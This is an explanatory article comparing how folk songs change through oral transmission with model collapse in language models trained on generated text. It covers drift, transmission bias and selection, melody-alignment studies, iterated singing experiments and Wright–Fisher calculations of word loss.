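# Song transmission and training on model-generated text: drift, selection and collapse

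## What is being compared when language models are likened to folk singers?

Song transmission is the passing of songs from one singer to another, mostly by ear. In a newer practice, developers train language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) partly on text that earlier models wrote. Both form a chain in which each learner works from what earlier ones produced, and the material changes along the way. Songs lose verses and gain new ones. Successive models can lose rare words and phrasings, and later variety or quality more generally, a decline that researchers call model collapse.

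A number of researchers and essayists have likened the two processes, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### Sharp's three factors

The best-known theory of how songs change comes from Cecil Sharp, an English music teacher who spent four years collecting folk music in the villages of Somerset. In *English Folk-Song* (1907), Sharp drew on about fifteen hundred tunes from more than 350 singers and players to argue that folk songs evolve, and that their evolution involves continuity, variation and selection.

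Continuity means that singers copy well enough for a song to stay recognisable. Henry Larcombe, a blind singer, gave Sharp eleven verses of a Robin Hood ballad that matched stanzas on an old printed sheet in the Bodleian Library in Oxford almost word for word. Sharp knew of no cheap copy that could have reached country singers, and concluded that they had preserved the words by memory alone for two hundred years. But the ballad had also appeared in books, so print may have helped preserve the words.

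Variation means that singers introduce changes. Larcombe constantly altered his tunes. When Sharp asked him to repeat a verse so that he could write down a changed phrase, Larcombe sang the phrase in yet another form. Sharp thought such changes were almost always unconscious. He traced them to a love of ornament, half-forgotten words, the fitting of old tunes to new verses, and some singers' fondness for a particular scale.

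Changes to a song spread if they please other people, and the rest disappear when the singer who made them dies. As Sharp put it, "The individual, then, invents; the community selects." He compared this to a flock of starlings, in which single birds keep darting out from the edge. The others usually ignore them, but now and then the whole flock follows one and turns.

According to Cecil Sharp House, Sharp's collaborator Maud Karpeles helped to get these principles written into the International Folk Music Council's definition of folk music. The Council, a body of scholars and enthusiasts founded after the Second World War, settled its wording in 1954, the year of its conference in São Paulo, and the conference proceedings include a paper by Karpeles on the subject (International Folk Music Council, 1955). The Council defined folk music as the product of a tradition that has evolved through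 oral transmission. Continuity links the present with the past, variation springs from "the creative impulse of the individual or the group", and the community selects which forms survive. The definition included songs by known composers once a community had absorbed and reworked them, but excluded popular songs that people took over ready-made and left unchanged.

The Council's members differed widely on what folk music was, as Bibliolore's *Defining folk music* recounts, so the definition did not reflect a consensus. Sharp put variation down to "forgetfulness, chance, accident and what not", whereas the Council spoke of a creative impulse. This difference bears on language models because accidents of copying have an obvious counterpart in a statistical program, while a creative impulse has a much less obvious one.

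### How a language model learns and writes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given".

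Developers train the model on a corpus, a body of text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions of sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages. The model thereby learns how often words occur together. *The Collapse of GPT*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of how often "president" goes with "Obama", with "Trump" or with "Hair Club for Men". The penalties are added up over the corpus, so common patterns contribute far more to the total than rare ones.

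Developers usually follow this stage, called pre-training, with further training on sample answers and on people's ratings of the model's replies.

To generate text, the software uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Most systems make likely tokens even more likely to be picked. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained two models on generated text for ten generations, using fairly typical settings. They set the "temperature" to 0.8, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and at each step they kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. Text generated this way contains slightly fewer rare words than the model's own probabilities would produce, even before a second model is trained on it.

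Model-generated text can reach a later training set by accident or by design. People post it on the web, and developers collect web pages in bulk for the next corpus, as the Science News article *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* describes. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the dangers of this loop widely known. Other developers train on a model's output on purpose. In *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (2025), a commentary on oral poetry, Kush Varshney of IBM Research points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied training data for many other models, and that a good number of them answer "GPT-4" when asked who they are.

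### Drift, transmission bias and selection

A variant is one of several versions of a song, verse, word or phrase in circulation. Three forces can change how common a variant is.

Drift is change caused only by chance in which variants get copied. Sharp took down one tune from two women in neighbouring parts of Somerset, Harriet Young and Susan Williams, who did not know each other. Both had heard it about thirty years before from travelling mummers, performers of folk plays. Each remembered a single verse, and Sharp never found the tune anywhere else. The two versions agreed note for note, and he told the story to show how accurate memory could be. It also shows how close a tune can come to extinction for reasons unrelated to its merits, since Sharp would not have found it if the two women had not happened to remember it.

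Guo and colleagues had each model write 50,000 passages to train the next. Suppose a model uses a phrase in one passage out of every 100,000. The chance that none of the 50,000 passages contains it is (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 61 per cent. If the next model learns only from these passages, the phrase will probably be lost, by chance rather than by selection.

Transmission bias is the tendency of learners to change what they copy in a particular direction. Singers often replace strange foreign names in a song with local ones, as Philip Bohlman describes in *The Study of Folk Music in the Modern World*. One such change would be an accident, but when singer after singer does the same, the foreign names disappear. In text, a model trained on both "dreamt" and "dreamed" might write the regular form slightly more often than its corpus did, and if its successors share this tendency, "dreamt"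 will fade. Guo and colleagues followed 200 English verbs through their chains and found that regular forms became more common.

Selection is change that occurs when people or programs keep some variants more than others because of the variants' own qualities. A Mrs Overd of Langport ended the tune of "Bruton Town" in four different ways, and used all four whenever she sang it. If her neighbours took up one ending because they liked it best, that was selection. Guo and colleagues applied selection to text by scoring every generated passage and keeping the best 70 per cent. In a parallel run they kept 70 per cent at random. They describe the random cut as a generic selection pressure, but in the terms used here it only reduces the sample, which adds to drift.

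What separates transmission bias from selection is where the change happens. Bias works inside the copying, while selection works on finished copies.

Sharp's factors do not correspond one to one with these forces. All of the forces require continuity, because without fairly faithful copying there are no stable variants to count. Variation supplies new variants, and it is transmission bias when the changes tend in one direction. Sharp's theory leaves out drift. He attributed the communal character of folk song to selection alone, and held that the causes of variation had "no material significance". Yet he also reported singers who cast nearly all their songs in the Dorian mode, one of the old scales. If most singers in a district had that habit, transmission bias would make the district's tunes Dorian without any listener having chosen it.

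### The mapping and its doubtful rows

With the forces defined, the likeness between the two chains comes down to a handful of pairings.

| In song | In language models | How well the pairing holds |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Model | Doubtful: a model learns from a whole corpus and may write for millions |
| Repertoire a community sings | Corpus | Fairly well: each is the stock that the next learner draws on |
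| Audience | Filter that decides which texts to keep | Doubtful: listeners may become the next singers, and a filter does not |
| Printed songbook | Archived human text | Partly: both are fixed copies to return to, but the archive is also the main teacher |

The main problem with comparing a singer to a model is scale. A village singer learned from a few people and sang to a few more. Many singers were active at once and made different mistakes, so a community could choose among variants, and one singer's oddities seldom spread far. The quirks of a widely used model appear in an enormous amount of text at the same time. Varshney compares such models to famous singers, who influence a tradition more than others do, and notes that developers have built hundreds of thousands of models on top of Meta's Llama. He also observes that the epic singers of Yugoslavia could be farmers, shopkeepers or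 nobles, whereas only very rich companies can afford to build a large model from scratch.

Learning from a whole corpus has the opposite effect. A model that trains on millions of documents is less likely to miss a phrase than a pupil who hears a song twice is to miss a verse. Guo and colleagues make this point about their own 50,000 passages, which is far more material than human learners receive in experiments. They expect the larger amount of text to slow the build-up of bias but not stop it. The scale of language models therefore weakens drift when they learn, though it may strengthen any shared bias when they write.

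The comparison between an audience and a filter is also inexact because, in Sharp's villages, the people who liked a variant were often the ones who went on to sing it. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the filter was a separate, larger model that graded passages on tasks such as question answering and summarising, but wrote none of the next generation's training text. Human users who rate a model's output are closer to an audience, though they do not usually train the next model either.

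Print and archives both preserve fixed copies. Sharp thought that print restrained a ballad's evolution, at least among educated singers, and Bohlman ranks writing as the most effective stabiliser of oral tradition. He adds that broadsides, cheap printed song sheets, also brought new songs into circulation, so print caused change as well as limiting it. The larger difference between singers and language models is how much they depend on fixed copies. Sharp's singers learned mainly by ear, with print at the edge of the tradition, while language models originally learned mostly from archived human writing.

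### A claim about generations and a claim about performers

The people who compare models with singers fall into two camps, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Some researchers focus on what happens over generations. Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024) make the case for this comparison in a one-page letter to *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. The letter relies on a long line of research into iterated learning, in which one person's output serves as the next person's input. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014) report in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* that unstructured artificial languages acquire structure as they pass through many learners who each see only a small part of them. Learners' biases explain only part of the outcome. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the need to communicate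 keeps real languages expressive as well as easy to learn. Guo and colleagues summarise the letter as arguing that this balance between simplicity and expressiveness explains why models degrade when they train on their own output, though they mistakenly credit the letter to Shumailov's group. In their own experiment, Guo and colleagues apply the idea to full-sized language models. They call the likeness a "structural correspondence", not a mathematical equivalence.

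The other camp is interested in how a single performer works. It starts from *The Singer of Tales* (1960), in which Albert Lord argued that Yugoslav epic singers composed as they performed, using stock phrases and scenes. Varshney goes through Lord's book passage by passage and matches the singer's apprenticeship to the making of a model. Listening to elders corresponds to collecting data, practising the phrases to pre-training, and singing before a critical audience to the later training on feedback. Shalizi (2026) reaches a related view with a shorter argument in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He calls generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition" because it works by formulas, as much of human culture does, and formulas are traditional.

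Henry Farrell credits Shalizi and Varshney with the comparison but objects to the role it gives the model. In his essay *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, he argues that a singer performs for particular people and shortens or stretches the tale to suit them. A model has no such relationship with its audience, he argues, and is better understood as a condensed form of the tradition itself. If Farrell is right, the model belongs beside the repertoire in the table, and retraining is more like recompiling the whole stock of songs from recent performances than like a pupil learning from a master.

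The claim about generations does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. A chain needs only learners whose output teaches other learners, whether they improvise from formulas or recite from memory. A model could resemble an epic singer in every detail and still belong to no chain, if its developers trained it on human writing alone. The singers are also different people. Lord's improvised long epics, while Sharp's would decline to sing a neighbour's song because they "could not sing it exactly right".

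Only the claim about generations can be used to predict what will be lost, and only once the cause of the loss is known. A forgotten verse looks the same whether bad luck, a singer's habits or a bored audience removed it, and the same is true of a phrase that models no longer write. The remedies differ, however. More singers or larger samples help against drift, but they do little against a bias that every learner shares, and they won't save a verse that listeners dislike or a passage that a filter marks down. Which of these forces dominates in a chain of singers, and which dominates in a line of models?

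## How do songs change as they pass from singer to singer?

Singers tend to keep short, predictable phrases and the notes on strong beats, and when they replace a note, they usually pick one close in pitch. These patterns suggest that chance alone doesn't decide how songs change. The evidence comes from versions of the same song that collectors took down from different people, and from experiments in which researchers passed melodies along chains of singers and recorded every copy.

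### Lining up melodies as biologists line up genes

Biologists compare proteins by writing each one as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and lining up the strings. Savage, Passmore and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence alignment of folk song melodies reveals cross-cultural regularities of musical evolution*, did the same with 10,062 folk melodies, 4,125 of them British or American and 5,937 Japanese. They used twelve letters, one for each note in a piano octave. According to Keio University's *Music evolves like genes* (2022), Savage converted all the melodies from staff notation by hand, singing along to each one.

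A program then lines up two melodies so that as many notes as possible match, leaving a gap where one melody has a note that the other lacks. Suppose one singer has the notes C C E G A G and another has C E G G G. One way to line them up is:

```
C C E G A G
C - E G G G
```

Four notes match. The A above a G is a substitution. The C above a gap is an insertion or a deletion, depending on which version is older. To measure how close two melodies are, Savage (2017), in *Measuring the cultural evolution of music*, the dissertation that introduced the method, divided the number of matching notes by the average length of the two melodies:

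percent identity = 100 × matching notes / average length

In the example this gives 100 × 4 / 5.5, or about 73 per cent. Savage's threshold for a close relationship was 85 per cent, so this pair would not qualify. Among the ten thousand melodies, the team found 328 closely related pairs. They then checked the alignments against the written music and corrected them by hand, because a string of pitches leaves out the rhythm.

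The Japanese and English-language songs showed the same three patterns of change. Final notes changed least, followed by notes on stressed beats, while unstressed and ornamental notes changed most. Singers added or dropped notes more often than they replaced one note with another. When they did replace a note, they mostly moved to the next note of the scale.

Keio University gives two possible reasons for the last pattern. Small steps may be easier to perform than large ones, or singers may be capable of large changes but fail to notice small ones. The two can't be distinguished from the written record, because a note that moves up a step is written the same way in both cases.

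The largest analysis in the dissertation covered only the British and American ballads, with notations dating from 1575 to 1972. Savage found that written versions changed more slowly than oral ones, as one would expect if print stabilises songs. The rate of change varied more than a hundredfold from one pair to another. Savage found no clear general trend towards simpler or more elaborate melodies.

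### Putting the rhythm back

The alignments depended on the hand corrections more than one might expect. In *Contrasting statistical patterns in melodic and molecular evolution reveal distinctive constraints*, McBride and Fitch (2026) tried to reproduce 242 of the corrected alignments with programs that used only pitch. Repeated notes are ambiguous to such programs. In the example above, the gap could fall on either the first C or the second, and only the rhythm shows which is right. With the best of many scoring rules, the correct alignment was among the top answers for 74 per cent of the pairs, but it was the only top answer in 13 per cent of those. For 17 per cent of the pairs, none of the rules put the correct alignment at the top.

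Rhythm also casts doubt on the finding that insertions and deletions outnumber substitutions, which looks the least secure of the three patterns. If one singer holds a C for a whole beat and another sings a C and then an E in the same beat, the second melody has an extra letter. Savage and colleagues counted this as an insertion, but the singer has only split a note, and the tune is no longer than before. A singer who lengthens a phrase to fit in an extra syllable has made a true insertion. The ballads contain both kinds of change, and McBride and Fitch suggest that telling them apart might alter the result.

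The preference for neighbouring pitches is better supported. Savage and colleagues counted how often singers swapped each pair of notes, but some swaps are common because the notes themselves are common. McBride and Fitch, using their own data, divided each count by the number expected from how common the notes were in the melodies. Substitutions still became about 20 per cent rarer with each additional semitone between the notes (a semitone is the smallest step on a piano). The main exception was the octave, whose two notes sound alike to most listeners.

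Those data came from thesession.org, a website where players of Irish traditional music post the tunes they know. Irish dance tunes have a fixed beat and parts of fixed length, so the researchers could divide the parts into equal time slots and compare two versions slot by slot. They compared 51,680 pairs of similar parts, taken from about 41,000 versions of tunes. As in the ballads, notes on strong beats changed least. Notes at the end of a bar changed most. This is consistent with the stability of a song's final note, because most bars end in the middle of a tune.

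McBride and Fitch suggest that players recognise a tune by its skeleton, the notes on the strong beats. The skeleton would also keep versions compatible when people play together, because a clash on a strong beat is easy to hear. They propose testing whether experienced listeners can identify tunes from the skeleton alone.

Rare notes were also much less stable than common ones. The correlation between how common a note was and how often it differed between versions was −0.95. Chance would produce some of this. If copying errors replaced notes at random from the tune's usual mix, a note that makes up 30 per cent of the mix would be replaced by itself 30 per cent of the time, so it would seem to change only 70 per cent as often as a very rare note. The actual difference can be larger. In Dorian tunes, the most changeable note differed between versions more than twice as often as the keynote.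 This doesn't prove that rare notes are disappearing, because the comparison doesn't show which version came first. Players may have introduced rare notes as often as they removed them.

### Are memorable phrases more likely to survive?

Janssen, Burgoyne and Honing (2017) proposed in *Predicting Variation of Folk Songs* that singers keep what is easy to remember. Their null hypothesis was drift, in which some phrases turn up in more versions of a song than others only because more singers happened to copy them.

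They worked with a Dutch collection of 4,125 songs, by coincidence the same number as Savage's ballads. Most of the songs come from fieldwork between 1950 and 1980, and the rest from songbooks. Experts had already sorted them into tune families, groups of melodies they judged to be versions of the same tune. For each of 9,639 phrases, a program searched the other versions in the family for a match. The researchers treated a phrase as more stable if more versions contained it.

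They then used seven properties of a phrase to predict p, the probability of finding it in another version:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Each x is one of the properties, each b is its weight, estimated from the data, and a differs between tune families. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a match. The table shows each weight and how the odds change when the property increases by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. For phrase length, one standard deviation is a little over two notes.

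| Property of the phrase | Weight | Effect on the odds of a match |
|---|---|---|
| More notes | −0.30 | 26% lower |
| More surprising notes | −0.24 | 21% lower |
| Later position in the song | −0.10 | 10% lower |
| Smaller steps between notes | +0.10 | 11% higher |
| More repeats within the song | +0.09 | 9% higher |
| More repetition inside the phrase | +0.08 | 8% higher |
| Leaps followed by a step back | +0.05 | 5% higher |

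To measure surprise, Janssen and colleagues trained a program on 1,000 other melodies from the collection to predict each note from the notes before it. A phrase's score is the average of −log p over its notes, where p is the probability the program gave to the note the singer sang. Language models are trained with the same penalty. In the Dutch songs, predictable phrases survived longer. Earlier research had left the direction of the effect open, because people sometimes remember unusual things better.

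Phrase length has the largest weight, but it is weaker evidence about memory than that weight suggests. A long phrase gives a singer more notes to get wrong, so it might change more often even if every note were equally easy to remember. The effect of surprise has no such simple explanation.

All seven properties together explained about 5 per cent of the variation, or 22 per cent when differences between tune families were included. That is enough to reject drift as the only cause, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest may well be drift. Some is error, since the program missed about 30 per cent of the matches that human experts would have found. Some comes from causes the researchers didn't measure, which could include audiences' preferences.

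### Do singers copy notes or patterns?

The musicologist Steven Jan disputes that single notes are the right unit for counting changes in a melody. Jan argues that people hear and remember melodies in short groups of notes, and that these groups are what singers pass on and listeners prefer. Jan calls the groups "musemes", after Richard Dawkins's "memes", and sees changes to single notes as side effects of what happens to the groups. *The Two Brothers* (Jan, 2018) responds to Savage's dissertation, but the objection also applies to the later paper, which still counted changes note by note.

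The paper takes its title from a ballad about a schoolboy whose brother kills him with a knife, by accident in some versions and on purpose in others. Savage's program had paired two versions from North Carolina, sung by Ellie Johnson in 1916 and Lucindie Freeman in 1918. Jan divides each melody into four groups. The second and fourth groups are identical in both versions, while the opening groups have a percent identity of only 71.4. A single score for the whole melody does not show that the changes fall in particular groups.

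Two versions of the third group differ even more. They match by just 14.3 per cent, so they would look unrelated by Savage's measure. Yet they fill the same place in the song and imply the same harmony, and a singer could use either without spoiling the tune. Jan thinks of the ballad as a stable frame with interchangeable parts. If so, a singer may replace a whole group at once, and a program that counts notes will record the change as several separate errors.

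Jan's objection is a good one, but it rests on a single ballad, which Jan divided into groups without testing how listeners hear them. The finding about strong beats also still holds, because an account based on a preference for certain groups would have to explain why the notes on those beats survive. The Irish tunes give Jan some support. McBride and Fitch found that when a short pattern recurs in a tune, a change in one place tends to go with a change in the other. Players seem to alter the pattern and then repeat the altered form.

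Nobody has settled what the right unit is. *Latent evolutionary signatures* (Warrell, Salichos and colleagues, 2024) tried to learn the units with a neural network, using chord sequences from American chart hits of 1958 to 1991. Its model predicted a song's period and genre better than models that ignored the order in which the songs appeared. But chart hits spread through recordings, so this is weak evidence about what a village singer remembers.

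### What the collectors left out

All of these comparisons depend on what somebody chose to write down. For the British and American melodies, Francis James Child selected the ballads for their words, and Bertrand Bronson later gathered the tunes that people sang to those words. A tune that people sang only to words Child left out is not in Bronson's collection, however popular it was. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that the Dutch collection favours certain regions and social groups.

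The methods narrow the record further, because they need at least two versions of a song to detect change. On the Irish website, only 1,874 of the 22,702 tune families have more than five versions. The 85 per cent threshold also excludes versions that have drifted far apart. When McBride and Fitch searched for related melodies by pitch alone, they found 71 per cent of the related pairs in the Irish collection and only 42 per cent in a Dutch collection of 18,618 pieces. The patterns researchers have found are therefore mostly of small changes in songs that did well.

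Dates are also a problem, because a collector's notebook records the day someone sang a song, and the singer may have learned it decades earlier. Jan points out that the four North Carolina versions of "The Two Brothers" were collected in a small area over about two years, so the order of collection doesn't show which singer learned from which.

Collectors also had to decide what counted as a note. Japanese folk singers use a great deal of ornament, and *What is a "Note"?* (Chiba, Ozaki and Savage, 2026) examines how far listeners agree when they write such songs down. Earlier work suggested that transcriptions disagree mainly because people have different ideas of what a note is. In Norway, the singer and researcher Unni Boksasp argues in *Lost in transcription* that standard notation is not fully workable for folk singing, although people use it for documentation, research and teaching.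 This matters for the finding that ornaments change most, because if two collectors wrote the same ornament down differently, comparing their transcriptions would show a change that no singer had made.

### Chains of singers in an experiment

In an experiment, researchers can record every copy and the order in which people made them. Anglada-Tort, Harrison and colleagues followed 3,424 melodies through twelve online experiments with 1,797 participants in the United States and India (*Large-scale iterated singing experiments reveal oral transmission mechanisms underlying music evolution*, 2023).

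In the basic procedure, a participant heard a few computer-generated tones and sang them back. Software measured the pitches and turned them into new tones for the next participant to hear and sing. The first melody in each chain was random, and its tones did not have to belong to any musical scale. The software also moved each melody up or down to suit the singer's range, so singers passed on the intervals, or pitch distances between consecutive notes, rather than the exact pitches.

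The first experiment used melodies of three tones, with 188 Americans and 590 chains of ten generations each. At the start, 36.4 per cent of the intervals were wider than seven semitones, the leap between the two "twinkles" in "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". By the last generation only 11.9 per cent were. The intervals also began to cluster around certain sizes, many of them close to steps in the Western scale. To measure the clustering the researchers used entropy:

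H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of intervals of size i. Entropy is high when many sizes are about equally common and low when a few dominate. It fell over the generations. Copying error, the distance between the melody a person heard and the one they sang, also fell, so the melodies had become easier to copy.

The trend must come from how people copied the melodies, which makes it a clear case of transmission bias. Drift in the sense of chance loss can't explain it, because every melody had exactly one singer in each generation. Selection can't explain it either, because nobody could drop one melody in favour of another.

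Longer melodies changed in similar ways. Five-tone melodies started out flat on average and developed an arch, rising and then falling. In another experiment, melodies began with four to twelve tones, and singers could add or drop tones. Melodies with ten or more tones almost disappeared, and lengths of six and seven became the most common. Within a few generations, the chains had reproduced small intervals and arched melodies, which are both widespread in the world's music.

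### Voice, memory and culture

To find out where the bias came from, the researchers then had 327 people match a single interval by moving a slider on the screen instead of singing it, and compared the results with those of people who sang. The singers drifted towards small intervals as before, but the people using the slider moved towards large ones, clustering around the octave. This is good evidence that the preference for small intervals comes largely from the difficulty of singing wide leaps.

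The comparison is imperfect because a slider has difficulties of its own, so the researchers also asked 415 people to rate how pleasant different intervals sounded, which involved no copying. People liked octaves, fifths and fourths, and the sung melodies moved towards the intervals with higher ratings. But pleasantness did not fully explain the results. In simulations, a rule based only on the size and direction of intervals reproduced the broad shape of the singing data, and a rule based only on the ratings reproduced some of the finer peaks. Combining the two rules matched the data better, but still not completely.

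The Irish tunes fit the idea that the voice matters. McBride and Fitch found that substitutions of seven or twelve semitones were much more common in them than in the ballads or the Japanese songs, and a fiddle player can make such leaps easily.

To test the effect of memory, Anglada-Tort and colleagues played a rapid series of random tones between the melody and the participant's attempt to sing it. In the groups that heard five or ten seconds of these tones, intervals shrank to an average about two semitones smaller than in a group that heard none. Melodies also became orderly sooner with the tones, and soonest with ten seconds of them, although all three groups ended at a similar level. Singers who can't quite remember a melody seem to fill in something simpler.

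To test the effect of culture, the team repeated the three-tone experiment with participants in India. The general trend was the same, but the intervals were smaller, averaging 3.25 semitones compared with 5.71 in the United States. American melodies tended to cluster around leaps of a fourth or a fifth, and Indian ones around steps of two or three semitones, which are important in many Indian scales. The two groups scored about equally on a test of singing accuracy, so skill is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the Indian group had only 54 people, and participants in both countries had probably heard much of the same international music online.

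### Why groups converged faster than individuals

In most of the experiments, a different person sang each generation of a chain. In two, one in each country, a single person sang the whole chain, copying their own earlier singing. These participants worked on several chains at once, and the software kept changing the pitch, to make earlier attempts hard to remember.

Although each person brings their own habits, songs passed from person to person quickly became simple and alike, while songs that one person repeatedly reproduced changed slowly and stayed more diverse.

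Anglada-Tort and colleagues suggest that personal quirks cancel out in a group. If a singer who likes to end on a rising note copies herself ten times, her habit has ten chances to shape the melody, but if she is one of ten singers, the next one doesn't share the habit and may well undo it. Nearly everyone prefers small intervals, however, so each new singer pushes the melody further toward them.

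A simpler explanation is also possible. People copied their own singing more accurately than other people's, so a melody changed less at each step and would have taken longer to reach the same point. The researchers say copying accuracy needs further study. They also can't rule out that people learned from their earlier attempts, despite the precautions. A standard model of such chains predicts the same outcome for both designs, but only if everyone has the same biases and nobody remembers earlier rounds, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.

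Copying between people also made the American and Indian melodies less alike. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.17 when the chains passed between people and 0.05 when they stayed within one person. Shared habits had made the melodies within each country more uniform, but those habits differed between the countries. Adding singers to a chain may therefore strengthen a bias that they all share.

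### Patterned copying and lost songs

Random tones became simpler as people copied them in the experiments, but Savage found no general trend towards simplicity in the collected ballads. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. A collected ballad had already been through many singers, who may have removed most of what was hard to sing. Singers also add ornaments on purpose, which their listeners may enjoy, whereas the participants in the experiments were only trying to repeat what they had heard. The experimental melodies also had no words and little or no rhythm.

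Collected songs and experiments both show that singers' copying errors are patterned, and that the patterns reflect what people find easy to sing, remember and recognise. Neither kind of evidence can show how often whole songs disappear, because a song that died out before a collector arrived left no versions to compare, and in the experiments every melody was guaranteed another singer.

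## What does copying by chance alone do to a repertoire or a corpus?

Copying by chance alone removes rare variants within a few generations and eventually leaves only one variant. Overall variety declines more slowly when each generation makes more copies. A village of twenty singers loses half its variety in about fourteen generations. A corpus of 100,000 words loses almost none in that time, although most of the words that appeared only once disappear.

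These figures come from the Wright–Fisher model, which the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s and early 1930s to describe how genes become more or less common by chance. Researchers have since applied it to first names, pottery and text.

### Drawing the next generation at random

Suppose that M singers in a village each know one version of a song's last verse. M new singers then replace them. Each new singer picks an old singer at random, regardless of which version that singer knows, and learns it perfectly. Two new singers may pick the same teacher, and some old singers may have no pupils. For text, M is the number of words in the corpus, and each word in the new corpus is a copy of a word picked at random from the old one.

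If k of the M old singers know a verse, its share is p = k/M. Each of the M new singers has a chance p of learning it, so the expected number who do is M × p = k, and on average the share doesn't change.

In any one village, chance copying typically changes a verse's share by about √(p(1 − p)/M) in a generation, where p is the current share and M is the number of singers. If ten of twenty singers know a verse, its share usually moves by about 11 percentage points. In a corpus, M is the number of words, so the share of a word form that makes up half of a 100,000-word corpus would move by about 0.16 points.

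A new singer misses the verse with a chance of 1 − p, so the chance that all M of them miss it is

(1 − p)^M

When singers copy verses by chance alone, a verse can disappear because nobody happens to learn it, and then nobody is left to teach it. A verse can also spread until every singer in the village sings it, and eventually one verse does. Because a verse's expected share never changes, its chance of taking over equals its starting share, k/M, where k of the M singers know it at the start. A verse that one singer in twenty knows has a 5 per cent chance of replacing all the others, even if it is no better than they are, and a 95 per cent chance of eventually disappearing.

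To measure variety, geneticists use the chance that two randomly chosen copies differ:

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of variant i. Now pick two singers at random from the new generation, allowing the same person to come up twice. With a chance of 1/M both picks are the same singer, and the verses match. Otherwise the picks are two people who each learned from a random old singer, so their verses differ with the old chance H. On average, then, diversity shrinks by the same factor in every generation, and after t generations it is

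H₀ × (1 − 1/M)^t

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, simulated this process and got results within half a per cent of the formula.

### Twenty singers and 100,000 words

The size of the population has very different effects on rare variants and on overall diversity.

| | 20 singers | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a variant with one copy disappears in one generation | 36% | 37% |
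| Diversity left after ten generations | 60% | 99.99% |
| Generations until diversity halves | about 14 | about 69,000 |

A variant with a single copy has almost the same chance of disappearing in both cases. Its share is 1/M, so that chance is (1 − 1/M)^M, which approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as M grows.

A larger corpus protects any given word from drift because it contains more copies of that word. A word that makes up one in 100,000 words of English would appear about a thousand times in a corpus of 100 million, and drift would be very unlikely to remove it in a hundred generations. But the larger corpus also contains rarer words, and some of these appear only once.

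Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a word lasts. If it starts with k copies in a large corpus, its chance of having disappeared after t generations is close to

e^(−k·gₜ)

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is 1 − e^(−g), with g the value before it. For a corpus of 100,000 words, this gives the following chances of loss.

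| Copies at the start | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically none | practically none | 14% |

As a rule of thumb, a word with ten times as many copies lasts about ten times as long.

The diversity measure barely reflects these losses, because the chance that two randomly chosen words match depends mostly on common words. A corpus can therefore lose most of its rarest words in ten generations and keep 99.99 per cent of its diversity. If a line of models trained on large samples becomes much more uniform in that time, something besides drift must be contributing, such as a temperature setting that makes likely tokens even more likely.

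Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the average time until a corpus loses its first variant, in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*. For given starting shares, the time is proportional to the number of copies made in each generation. In their simulations of 100 variants with a million copies per generation, the first loss came after an average of 46 generations, as the formula predicted. The formula also predicted the first loss in a small neural network repeatedly retrained on its own output.

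Real populations don't fit all of the model's assumptions. If most young singers learn from the two best-known performers, the repertoire of a village of twenty drifts like that of a much smaller village. Singers also don't all retire at once. *Random copying in space* (2011) describes the Moran model, in which a new copy replaces one individual at a time. This changes how one counts time, but the shares still change purely by chance.

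### A language model that only counts words

The comparison with drift is exact for a unigram model, a very simple language model that ignores context and gives each word a probability equal to its share of the corpus. Training a model that ignores context to minimize the total −log p penalty would produce these same probabilities. The program generates a new corpus by drawing M words with these probabilities, then trains the next model by counting them. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that this procedure is the Wright–Fisher model, with words in place of genes.

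Riis's theorem also covers the case where each generation replaces only part of the corpus. The program keeps a random selection of the current words and generates the rest. If α is the fraction it replaces, a word with one copy disappears when the program discards that copy, which has a chance of α, and then fails to generate the word again, which has a chance of about e^(−α). The chance of losing it in one generation is therefore

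α × e^(−α)

That is 37 per cent when the program replaces everything, 30 per cent when it replaces half and 19 per cent when it replaces a quarter.

Replacing only a fraction α of the corpus in each round slows drift, but less than proportionally. The variance of the change in a word's share is α(2 − α) times what it would be under full replacement. Replacing half the corpus therefore leaves three-quarters of the variance, because the choice of which half to keep is also random. Whatever the value of α, a word that starts with k copies out of M still has a 1 − k/M chance of eventually disappearing. The kept words come from the current corpus, which is largely generated text after a few rounds, so keeping them is not the same as returning to the original.

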